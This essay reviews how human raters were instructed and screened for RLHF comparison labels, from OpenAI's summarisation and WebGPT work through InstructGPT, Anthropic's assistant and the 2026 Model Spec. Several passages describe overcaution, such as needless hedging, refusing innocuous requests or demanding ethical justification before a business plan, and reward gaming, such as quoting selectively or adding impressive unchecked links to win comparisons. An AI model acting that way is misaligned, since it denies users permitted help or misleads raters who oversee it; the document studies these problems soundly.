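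Low confidence also partly reflects how close a comparison is. Even the researchers agreed with each other on only 65% of the hardest pairs, so filtering by confidence probably removed difficult cases along with careless work. Those cases matter for a reward model because it has to rank similar outputs from the same model during reinforcement learning. There was less to gain from dropping weaker raters because the researchers had already dismissed the worst.

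All this assumes that the errors are mostly random. When raters share a bias, as they apparently did towards copied sentences in 2019, a model trained on more of their labels only learns the bias more reliably. Removing raters who disagree with their colleagues could make the bias worse.

Filtering was more useful for testing, because wrong test labels lower the highest accuracy a reward model can score. When choosing between reward models, the researchers used only the higher-confidence labels in their test set.

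### What discussion achieved

Researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other. This is the highest agreement rate in the project, but also the hardest to interpret, because Stiennon and colleagues don't report how many comparisons they discussed, how they chose them, or whether anyone judged them again later.

The result suggests that discussion could resolve most of the disagreements. If the researchers had held firm and incompatible views about what a summary should do, talking would not have brought them so close to agreement. One may have noticed an error that the other had missed, or they may have settled how a rule applied to an awkward case.

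Higher agreement doesn't show that the agreed choices were better. Suppose two researchers each have an 83% chance of being right, as in the error model. Both are right on 69% of comparisons, both are wrong on 3%, and they disagree on the other 28%. If they settle every disagreement by coin flip, agreement rises to 100%, but their joint choice is right on 69% plus half of 28%, or 83%, the same as either researcher alone.

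Two separate pairs of researchers could discuss the same comparisons to test whether discussion makes their judgments more accurate or people merely give way to each other. If people merely gave way, the two pairs would reach the same verdict only 72% of the time. If discussion made each pair right 95% of the time, their verdicts would match about 90% of the time, provided their remaining errors were independent. The same people could also judge new comparisons alone. If they then agreed more often than before, it would mean that discussion had clarified the standard and not just settled the cases they discussed.

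### From Reddit posts to whole books

OpenAI made feedback between raters a regular part of its next summarisation project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021). The model summarised short passages of a novel, then summarised those summaries, and continued until it had covered the book. The project used a similar training process and many of the same raters as before. A second rater often commented in detail on a rater's work, and the first could respond.

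The project also addressed length, a gap in the 2020 instructions. Raters had tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models had learned to write up to the length limit. OpenAI reported that raters preferred the larger model's summaries to those by Reddit users 70% of the time, or 65% after controlling for length. Wu and colleagues therefore told raters to choose the summary that was better for its length, so a 200-word summary was held to a higher standard than a 100-word one. With this instruction, length had an insignificant effect on judged quality.

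For the final evaluation, two raters read each book in full and scored the models' summaries of it. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the models' summaries was better. The models differed in size and training, so many of these comparisons were probably easier than choosing between two outputs of one model. During training, raters saw only the text the model had been given, which at the higher levels consisted of earlier summaries. They agreed less often when they judged those earlier summaries to be less coherent.

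## WebGPT: a video, a written procedure and cited evidence

An answer to an open question, unlike a summary, usually comes with nothing to check it against. To try to address this, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web, collect passages from the pages they opened and write a paragraph-length answer citing those passages (*WebGPT*, 2021). Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters then compared two answers to the same question, each with its own quotations.

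A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, and the project collected about 21,500 of them, or roughly 3,600 hours of rating. It also collected about 6,000 demonstrations of how to answer a question with the browser. The researchers hired 10 freelancers through Upwork and 46 through the data company Surge AI, most of them with at least an undergraduate degree, and paid them by the hour. Five people produced about half of all the data, so their habits could have had a large influence on the reward model.

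Raters received a video and a detailed instruction document. Candidates first completed a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The researchers also judged about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater to measure agreement.

### The seven steps

To reduce label noise, the researchers broke each comparison into seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered. A flag ends the comparison.
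2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any reference the answer relies on.
4. Mark how well each claim in the answer is supported and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and coherence.
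7. Weigh everything up and rate which answer is more useful overall.

The comparison ratings used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "Equally good" in the middle.

For most of the project, raters had to complete every step only 10% of the time. Otherwise, they only had to give the final rating. Towards the end, the researchers removed the question flags, which they thought raters were overusing, and required ratings for unsupported information and coherence every time. The researchers could have checked whether raters agreed more often when they had to complete every step, but they report no such comparison.

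### Support instead of truth

The procedure simplified the raters' task mainly by asking them to judge whether a claim was supported, meaning "either backed up by a reliable reference, or common knowledge", without having to research whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues considered independent research too difficult and subjective. Reading the same quotations gives raters the same evidence, which they might not have if they each searched the web. The researchers say this improves agreement, but they give no agreement rate for the same answers without references.

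Raters still had to decide which sources to trust and what counts as common knowledge. The researchers describe their rules for rating sources as difficult judgement calls that they did not expect everyone to accept.

For the final rating, raters were to use their best judgement while roughly following five criteria in order of priority. For example, suppose answer A to the question about bread in the fridge explains in two sentences how starch recrystallises and quotes a university's food-science page. Answer B gives the same explanation and quotation, then adds that freezing almost halts the process, with another quotation from that page. It also claims, without a source, that sourdough never goes stale in the fridge, and it ends with a few well-sourced sentences about the history of sourdough.

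| Criterion, highest priority first | Answer A | Answer B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported information | None | Sourdough never goes stale in the fridge | A |
| Answers the core question | Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Additional helpful information | None | Freezing almost halts staling | B |
| Coherence and correct citations | Good | Good | Equal |
| Irrelevant information | None | History of sourdough | A |

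A rater who follows the order picks A. But the order was only a rough guide. Like the 2020 list of qualities for summaries, it did not specify how much one criterion outweighs another, so a rater could reasonably decide that the advice about freezing outweighs one stray claim.

Now suppose B supports the sourdough claim with a quotation from a bakery's website. A rater who trusts the bakery will find nothing unsupported in B, so the advice about freezing becomes the most important difference and the rater picks B. A rater who distrusts the bakery still picks A. The claim is false in both cases, but the raters now disagree about a source instead of a fact. Researchers can reduce that kind of disagreement in advance, for example with a rule about commercial websites.

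### Agreement, and what the reward model learned from

WebGPT's raters agreed with the researchers on 74% of comparisons and with each other on 73%. These rates are close to the 73% and 72% for OpenAI's summaries, but Nakano and colleagues counted a neutral label against a non-neutral one as half a match, while the summary researchers excluded comparisons where either person had no preference. If exactly one of two WebGPT raters chose "Equally good" on a fifth of comparisons, and they never both did, an overall rate of 73% would mean that they agreed on 79% of the rest. Nakano and colleagues don't report the share of neutral labels. WebGPT's raters may therefore have agreed somewhat more often than the summary raters, despite judging answers on a much wider range of subjects. Some pairs were probably easy, though, because the answers came from models of different sizes and stages of training.

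Raters agreed with the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that they had learned something close to the researchers' standard. OpenAI's 2019 raters, by contrast, may have developed their own. Without an agreement rate between researchers, it's hard to say how much of the remaining disagreement came from the task itself.

The researchers used only the final rating for training and merged "much better" with "better", so 10 minutes of work produced one of three values: A, B or a tie. For a tie, they trained the reward model to predict a 50% chance for each answer. Training it to predict some of the other annotations as well did not significantly improve its accuracy. The final rating may already have contained most of the useful information, or raters may have skipped the optional annotations too often. The steps could still have been worthwhile if they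 made raters examine the claims before choosing. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points.

The researchers also surveyed everyone who had completed at least 32 tasks, running two surveys about comparisons and one about demonstrations. They received 41 ratings for each statement. They plotted the responses to "It was clear from the instructions what I was supposed to do" but discussed only those to the other statements. The vast majority of respondents enjoyed the task, thought the pay was fair and were glad to have done it, while a significant minority found it repetitive.

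Even very high clarity ratings would be weak evidence that raters understood the task in the same way. People who left during or soon after the trial did not receive the survey, and those who stayed could have felt confident while misapplying the instructions. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), 86% of the 307 participants called their instructions clear or very clear, but their accuracy averaged 79% and ranged from 41% to 99%. A more revealing question in the OpenAI survey asked raters which shortcuts they had found. Shortcuts were a likely cause of the copying problem in 2019.

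### Short instructions for the Reddit comparison

To compare the model's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, Nakano and colleagues hired new raters who had never seen the detailed instructions. They removed the references from the model's answers and, in a short guide, asked the raters which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and "which answer would be more helpful to the person who asked this question". The raters also had to use a search engine to check any claim that was not obvious to them. The main procedure avoided this kind of independent research.

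The researchers wanted this test to resemble real use, and worried that their detailed criteria might not match what users care about. They removed the references from the model's answers because Reddit answers rarely have any, and raters could have used them to tell which answer was the model's. In Coyne's terms, labels made with the detailed instructions extended the designers' judgement, while labels made with the short ones were meant to be evidence of what the people asking would want.

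Nevertheless, the researchers put more trust in a second evaluation, which compared the model's answers with those of people using the same browser. Raters followed the detailed procedure, which the researchers considered more consistent and easier to interpret. With minimal instructions, it's harder to know why a rater chose an answer, and claims without references are hard to check even with a search engine. The researchers also noted that Reddit users often want an original, simplified explanation, and didn't want raters to reward that.

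Raters preferred the best model's answers to Reddit answers 69% of the time and to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the comparison answers, the raters and the use of references also changed. There is no agreement rate for the raters with short instructions, though Röttger and colleagues' results with a short definition suggest it may have been low.

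### Whether the video helped

Nakano and colleagues gave all their raters the video along with the document, the trial and the shared comparisons, so the video's own effect is unknown. Other annotation projects used videos too. *Controlled Text Reduction* (2022) describes paying annotators $4 to watch a 20-minute video, and *Learning Action Conditions from Instructional Manuals for Instruction Understanding* (2022) describes a video version of the written instructions. Neither project appears to have measured its video's effect, and there seems to be no published experiment that tests video against written guidance for people comparing AI answers.

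The most direct test of video comes from plant identification. In *Lights, Camera…Citizen Science* (2014), Starr, Schweik and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and asked them to find five invasive plant species in Massachusetts. Volunteers with text and images identified 81% of their plants correctly. Those who also had videos identified 92% correctly, as did a group trained in person with the option of watching videos. The evidence is modest because only 76 people remained in the analysis, they chose which plants to submit, and more people dropped out of the video group than the text group. Starr and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found no difference between text and multimedia training.

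Video may also be better suited to teaching people to label plants than to rate answers, because it can show the exact leaf or stem to look for, and helpfulness can't be pointed to in that way. A video for raters could mainly show somebody reasoning through a comparison, which a written worked example can do as well.

There is better evidence that examples help annotators. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 annotators mark surgical instruments in 14,040 images. Some annotators received minimal text, some received a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, and some received the longer text with pictures. The longer text alone made no significant difference, although professional annotators had expected detailed descriptions to help. Adding pictures reduced severe errors by a median of 34% across five annotation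 providers, mostly on difficult images. When annotators compare AI responses, the nearest equivalent of a picture is probably a worked example in which the responses are close in quality.

Written instructions can still be useful. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* compared vague standards with clear rules and found that the rules improved performance. A longer document helps only if it settles cases that raters would otherwise judge differently.

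Practice with corrections also looks promising. Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, built an interactive tutorial for workers who marked facts in sentences, such as where a person was born. Workers received immediate feedback and could not continue until they had corrected every mistake. The researchers then removed workers who did badly on test questions. Of the facts the remaining workers marked, 77% were correct, compared with 50% for an earlier group who labelled the same sentences without this programme. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the tutorial and how much from removing weak workers.

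*Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (2024) had raters choose the better of two AI-generated videos, a task closer to WebGPT's. Before training, one group's choices ranked the models differently from those of experienced crowdworkers. After training with instructions and examples, the results were comparable to those of professionals. Each group had only five raters.

Feedback from researchers may also help. In *TofuEval* (2024), which studied dialogue summaries, annotators explained their labels in writing, which let the researchers find faulty reasoning and gaps in their own guidelines. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.1 to 0.3 after further training. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), annotators divided citizens' written contributions into separate arguments and met a third of the way through to discuss their disagreements. A measure of how much their divisions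 differed then fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Neither project had a control group, so practice alone could explain some of the improvement.

On this evidence, a developer with a limited budget has more reason to pay for worked examples and practice with corrections than for a video. But most of the support comes from tasks with a right answer, and the benefit could be smaller when raters have to weigh one quality against another.

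### Plausible, supported and false

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind separated support more sharply from the other qualities of an answer. They trained a model called GopherCite to back each answer with a single verbatim quotation. Raters first decided whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question in conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning it came with enough evidence to convince the rater that the whole answer was true.

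An answer could pass one test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with outside seeds, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters marked this supported but implausible, presumably because it didn't explain why. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered "Castleford", but its quotation mentioned only the team. Raters marked this plausible but unsupported.

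If only one answer passed both tests, raters had to prefer it. Otherwise they chose for themselves, with some guidance to favour helpful, fluent answers that were quick to read. This left less room for personal trade-offs than WebGPT's rough order of priorities. The definition of support was also stricter, because raters could not use their own knowledge to fill gaps in the quotation, although they could use it to reject an answer they knew to be false.

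Menick and colleagues accepted raters for the training data only if they matched the researchers at least 85% of the time, excluding ties, on plausibility, support and overall preference. In the first round, 24 of 100 candidates passed a test of 20 comparisons. Such a short test can't reliably separate good raters from lucky ones. If every candidate had a 75% chance of matching the researchers on each preference, about 23 in 100 would still match on at least 17 of 20. The real test was harder to pass by luck because it covered all three judgements. The 85% was an entry requirement, so it isn't comparable with WebGPT's measured agreement of 74%.

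Before each new task, raters also judged four easy examples and then saw the correct choices with reasons. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than three right. Later the same year, DeepMind's Sparrow project also gave raters evidence to judge.

Careful screening did not stop raters from accepting false claims. The researchers tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers both supported and plausible, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as plausible and supported.

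Under the written definition, the raters should have marked the answer as unsupported, since they knew it was false. Their comments suggest that they noticed the problem. Menick and colleagues say that such cases had not come up in the training data, so their quality checks had missed them. They also blame the format, because the model has nothing to quote in support of the true answer if no page states that Red Bull can't make wings grow. An agreement rate would not reveal this kind of error.

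WebGPT did better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. WebGPT's raters had to consider whether each source was trustworthy, while the main GopherCite instructions told raters to assume that Wikipedia was always correct. The systems differed in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to these instructions. WebGPT sometimes relied on poor sources, and in one answer it stated that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

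Even a reliable source can mislead when the model chooses what to quote. A model could cite one study and leave out several that failed to replicate it, and a rater who sees only the quotation could not tell. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure gives models an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The same risk applies to the much longer cited research reports that raters compare in 2026.

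Both teams suggest debate as a remedy, with a second model searching for evidence against the first model's claims. In the bread example, the second model might counter the bakery's page with a food scientist's measurements of stale sourdough. Raters could then reject the claim without doing their own research, but they would have to decide which of the two sources to believe.

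## InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant: a written definition or the rater's own judgement

WebGPT and GopherCite answered questions, and their raters had quotations to check. People also ask assistants to write stories, suggest ideas and draft emails, and for those requests raters often have no evidence to look up. InstructGPT is a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained to follow written requests. In its comparison data, 45.6% of the prompts asked for new text, 11.2% asked for ideas and only 15% were questions.

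In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each described comparisons they had collected from human raters for a general assistant. OpenAI gave its raters a written definition of helpfulness, with examples and a rule for trade-offs, while Anthropic left raters largely to their own judgement. OpenAI's raters seem to have agreed more often, but the projects differed in many other ways, so the definition may not be the reason.

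### OpenAI's definition and its trade-off rule

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took about four-fifths of the prompts for their comparisons from customers trying out earlier versions of the models. Raters wrote the rest. A rater couldn't ask a customer what a prompt meant, so the researchers told raters to infer the intention as best they could and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. The researchers acknowledge that a rater's reading could differ from what the customer meant.

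The instructions defined a helpful output as one that should "follow the user's intention, and help the user solve their task." They gave six examples of helpful behaviour:

- Write in clear language.
- Answer the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly.
- Remember that users live in different countries, so "football" shouldn't be taken to mean American football.
- If a request is too confusing, ask for clarification and explain what is confusing about it.
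- Don't ramble, write at excessive length or repeat information from the question.
- Don't invent context unless the task calls for it. A polite reply to an email shouldn't claim that the user is busy this time but free next weekend, whereas an email to Socrates has to make something up.

Raters also had to consider whether an output was truthful, meaning accurate and not misleading, and whether it was harmless to people, property, institutions and the environment. When these criteria conflicted with helpfulness, raters were to prefer the more truthful and harmless output by default. They were to prefer the more helpful one only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medical advice, legal advice, therapy or loan applications.

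Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A correctly advises blotting the stain and rinsing it with cold water, and stops there. Answer B also explains how to blot without rubbing, what kind of detergent to use and how to dry the jumper so that it keeps its shape, but it includes the false claim that every wine stain becomes permanent after an hour. B is much more helpful, the error is slight and laundry is not a high-stakes subject, so a rater should choose B. Changing any one of these facts reverses the choice:

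| Change to the case | Why the exception no longer applies | Answer to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| None | It applies | B |
| A gives the same full instructions as B | B is not much more helpful | A |
| B also recommends bleach, which damages wool | B is more than slightly worse on truth and harm | A |
| The user asks about treating a burn, and the answers differ in the same way | Medical advice is high-stakes | A |

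Unlike the ranked criteria for OpenAI's summaries and for WebGPT, this rule specifies how far one quality can outweigh another, though only in words such as "much" and "slightly", which raters can read differently. If two raters agree 90% of the time on whether each of the three conditions holds, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three only about 73% of the time. They will choose the same answer somewhat more often, because a single failed condition is enough to make A the winner.

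When two outputs were similarly helpful but wrong in different ways, OpenAI also told raters to prefer the one less likely to harm the end user, or to mark a tie if they couldn't tell. For other borderline cases, the researchers relied on the rater's own preference, and suggested asking which output you would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

The InstructGPT researchers first asked raters to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how somebody might use it. They replaced the question with more specific ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

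### Different priorities in training and evaluation

OpenAI used this trade-off rule in its final evaluation, but it told raters labelling the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. A thorough answer with a moderately serious error could therefore win a comparison in training and lose the same comparison in the evaluation. Neither label would be noise, because each would follow the instructions raters had at the time.

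Ouyang and colleagues write that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. But prioritizing these in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. The right level of caution depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse might also turn down innocuous requests. The researchers left this problem for later work.

The wording of the instructions probably affected the model's behaviour. InstructGPT tended to hedge when it should have given a direct answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, so raters who followed the instructions may have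 helped make the model less useful.

A written standard also has little effect on situations that raters rarely see. The evaluation instructions called for outputs that correct a false premise, as when a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Yet when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of correcting the premise. The researchers attribute this to having few training prompts that contained false premises.

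### Screening and agreement at OpenAI

OpenAI hired about 40 raters through Upwork and Scale AI, and chose them with four tests. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, wrote replies to delicate prompts and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own labels on both the flagging and the ranking, and an average of six out of seven for the written replies, but made the final selection subjectively. Those hired went through onboarding and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

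For each prompt, raters saw between four and nine outputs. They scored each one from one to seven, answered a set of yes-or-no questions about it and then ranked them all, with ties encouraged for outputs of similar quality. Ranking saves time, since four outputs yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. But these comparisons are not independent, because a rater who misreads the prompt may get many of them wrong. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted, so they trained it on all the comparisons from a prompt at the same time.

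Raters who had produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). The researchers also hired a separate group from the same suppliers, called held-out raters, who took no screening test and produced no training data. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points).

Surprisingly, the unscreened group agreed more, by too much to be chance. Their comparisons may have been easier, because the held-out raters worked only on evaluation, which compared models of different sizes and stages of training. Also, the screening selected people for agreement with the researchers and sensitivity to difficult content, neither of which guarantees agreement with other raters. Whatever the reason, raters didn't need screening to reach 70–80% agreement on these prompts.

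Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much the reward model depended on particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained the model on labels from four and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the fifth group, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels were used in training. Most of what the reward model learned therefore carried over to other raters, at least those OpenAI had selected and instructed in the same way.

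### Anthropic's reliance on intuition

Anthropic also had a written account of helpfulness. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and OpenAI adapted these three criteria for InstructGPT. In Anthropic's account, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely and efficiently as possible, provided this isn't harmful. It asks follow-up questions when it needs more information and responds with suitable sensitivity and discretion. Ideally, it also redirects ill-informed requests. For example, it might suggest a different approach to a user who asks how to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level programming language.

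Askell and colleagues chose the three words because they were simple and memorable, and called the criteria "subtle and ambiguous". They considered all three at least somewhat subjective, and wrote that whoever deploys an assistant must take responsibility for how the terms are defined.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic mostly declined to define "helpful" and "harmless" for raters. They explain that they wanted to test training techniques, not to prescribe what the terms mean. They also thought human feedback was most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. A detailed definition would have required the researchers to formalise some of those intuitions themselves. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would repay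 the cost about as well as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering.

This is close to descriptive annotation, but the researchers did not try to recruit a representative group. They selected raters mainly by their writing, because they guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the assistant would also judge its answers better. Spot-checking someone's writing was also simpler than checking their labels. The researchers first invited experienced US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Of the roughly 20 who produced about 80% of the data, they kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They vetted workers from Upwork in a similar way, and did not filter anyone by label agreement.

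Each rater asked the assistant for help with a task of their own choosing. At every turn, the rater saw two possible responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, and the helpfulness collection grew to about 118,000 comparisons.

Anthropic's raters worked on harm in a separate task, where they tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. They therefore seldom had to weigh helpfulness against harm within one comparison, which OpenAI's trade-off rule required its raters to do. Anthropic dealt with that conflict later, when it combined the helpfulness and harm datasets. A reward model trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on a mixture could learn both.

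### One rule about honesty

The researchers told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. But they did not expect raters to do much fact-checking, and raters often preferred responses with broken links. Bai and colleagues say that a broken link is probably among the easiest lies to expose.

A link makes an answer look well researched, and a rater who doesn't click on it has no reason to mark the answer down. Anthropic's rating task, unlike WebGPT's, had no step for checking sources. More labels wouldn't have corrected a mistake as common as trusting an unchecked link.

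The reward model also made errors of this kind on Anthropic's own test questions. It picked the intended answer on 86% of them, but on three it was confidently wrong, scoring a thorough, sophisticated-sounding response with misleading information above an honest admission of ignorance. In one of the three, about US presidential elections, the higher-scoring response described the Electoral College fluently but gave the total number of electors as 270. The total is 538, and 270 is the number needed to win. Anthropic's researchers had written that response, and the reward model had been trained only on text by AI models, so the example may exaggerate how often it made such mistakes in practice.

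In a later check of about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the raters about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor compared with that in OpenAI's projects.

### Whether the definition made the difference

It is natural to conclude that OpenAI's definition raised agreement from about 63% to 73% or more. But the two projects differed in nearly everything that could affect the figure:

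| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "helpful" | Written definition, examples and trade-off rule | Largely the rater's own, with an instruction to reward honesty |
| Source of the prompts | Mostly customers | The rater's own conversation |
| Selection of raters | Tests against researchers' labels; none for held-out raters | Quality and variety of their writing |
| Form of the comparison | Rank four to nine outputs, ties allowed | Choose between two responses, no ties |
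| Who agreed with whom | Raters with each other | Raters with researchers |
| Agreement | 72.6%; 77.3% for held-out raters | About 63% |

The agreement figures measure different things. Raters may share a standard with each other but not with the researchers, as OpenAI's raters may have in 2019. Anthropic's raters could have agreed with each other 70% of the time and still matched the researchers on only 63% of comparisons.

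The 63% is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 68% from 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was poor, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The sample came from data that included the harm task, so if it reflected the usual mix, raters in nearly a third of the comparisons were choosing the more harmful response, not the more helpful one.

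Differences in the prompts may matter even more. Anthropic's raters had written the requests themselves and knew what they wanted, while a researcher reading the conversation afterwards had to guess. If a rater asked for a birthday poem and chose the sillier one because the recipient likes silly poems, a researcher could reasonably prefer the other. At OpenAI, both raters were usually reading a stranger's prompt, so neither knew more than the other. Agreement could therefore be lower in Anthropic's data even if its labels more accurately recorded what the person asking wanted.

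Some of the differences should have raised Anthropic's agreement rather than lowered it. Anthropic left out comparisons where the rater expressed only the weakest available preference, which should have removed many close calls. OpenAI's screening also doesn't convincingly explain its higher figure, because the unscreened raters agreed even more.

Anthropic's largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the raters did, even though it was trained only on raters' labels. This suggests that part of the disagreement came from mistakes or personal tastes that averaged out over many labels. A clearer definition might have reduced both, but so might more practice or more time per comparison.

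The contrast between the projects therefore fits the idea that a written definition raises agreement, but it can't establish this or show how large the effect is. Röttger and colleagues' randomised experiment with hateful posts provides better support. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect labels.

A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one with OpenAI's definition and one without. The people who wrote the prompts should also report which answer they preferred. If the definition made raters agree more with each other but less with the people who wrote the prompts, it would have made the labels more consistent but less useful as evidence of what users want.

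### Both assistants won their comparisons

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 some examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

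Anthropic's raters preferred the trained assistant to the model it started from. They also chose its responses over professional writers' responses about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warn against treating this as typical of real tasks.

A project can therefore train a popular assistant from labels with a rather low agreement rate. The error model gives a rough estimate of how many more labels the extra noise requires. If raters and researchers are equally accurate, a match of 63% means that each is right about 75% of the time, while a match of 72.6% means about 84%. A label provides about 0.20 bits of information about which answer is better at the lower accuracy, and about 0.36 at the higher. Anthropic would then have needed about 1.8 times as many labels as at the higher accuracy to get the same information. That may be worthwhile if careful screening and checking would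 nearly double the cost of a label. Other researchers have since tried to estimate and correct the noise in Anthropic's data.

This calculation assumes random errors, but the raters' preference for non-working links was systematic. Anthropic's evaluation would not have exposed it either, because the raters who judged the finished assistant were similar to those who had trained it and worked in the same way. An assistant that had learned to add impressive links would have won more comparisons.

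### Whatever the rater finds more useful

Lambert (2023) notes that he derived his public *Comparison Labeling Instructions* partly from InstructGPT's guidelines, but he leaves out much of OpenAI's guidance. He defines helpful as "whatever answer you personally find more useful" and asks raters which response they would prefer to get back from the chatbot. OpenAI had suggested a similar question for borderline cases, but Lambert made it the whole standard.

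Raters marked their preference on a scale from one to eight. The scale had no tie, so raters who leaned towards one had to choose four (slightly prefer A) or five (slightly prefer B). If a topic was unfamiliar, they were to do some light research or skip the task. Lambert also noted that chatbots at the time often said they could do a task without doing it, or let a response turn into an imaginary conversation between a human and an AI. Raters were also to look out for unfinished responses.

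Raters use these checks to look for particular defects, but they judge everything else by personal preference. The instructions don't define truthfulness or harmlessness or explain how to trade them off. In the wool jumper example, a rater who likes detail should pick B and a rater who likes brevity should pick A. Both would be following the instructions correctly, so a low agreement rate would be hard to interpret. This approach also assumes that raters have a settled preference.

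### What the companies publish now

Both companies now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents, though they are increasingly important in AI development.

OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec, and last revised it on 29 October 2026. The October 2025 version opened with the aim of creating models that are "useful, safe, and aligned with the needs of users and developers" (OpenAI, 2025). The new version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now have to understand people's intentions and values, because they take more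 consequential actions in situations their instructions don't address.

Helpfulness is not one of the five values. The nearest is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). This resembles the InstructGPT definition but also covers the user's aims beyond the task in the prompt.

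In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage that bears directly on comparison labels. According to the passage, a model falls short if it follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval", but it also shouldn't decide privately what someone "really" wants. It should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. If a user wants to send an angry email, for example, the model can mention that they might regret it, but the decision remains theirs.

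A rater normally chooses between two answers right after reading them, so the label mostly records immediate approval. To apply the new standard, the rater would have to imagine how a stranger would feel about each answer after some reflection. Raters could easily disagree about that, even if they agreed on which answer was better written.

OpenAI's October revision removes most of the detailed style guidance, although raters often disagree about matters of style such as length and clarity. The company still has views on these matters. On the same day, it changed the GPT-6 model in ChatGPT to give some users more concise and less flattering answers, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). An earlier revision, in August, clarified how models should handle false premises, the problem behind InstructGPT's answer about eating socks.

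In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains why it wrote so much down. It argues that the meaning of "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context and on value judgements, which greater intelligence can't settle by itself. The Spec therefore includes pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that follows the Spec and one that doesn't. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the response that follows the Spec supplies the plan, while the other first asks the user to address ethical concerns.

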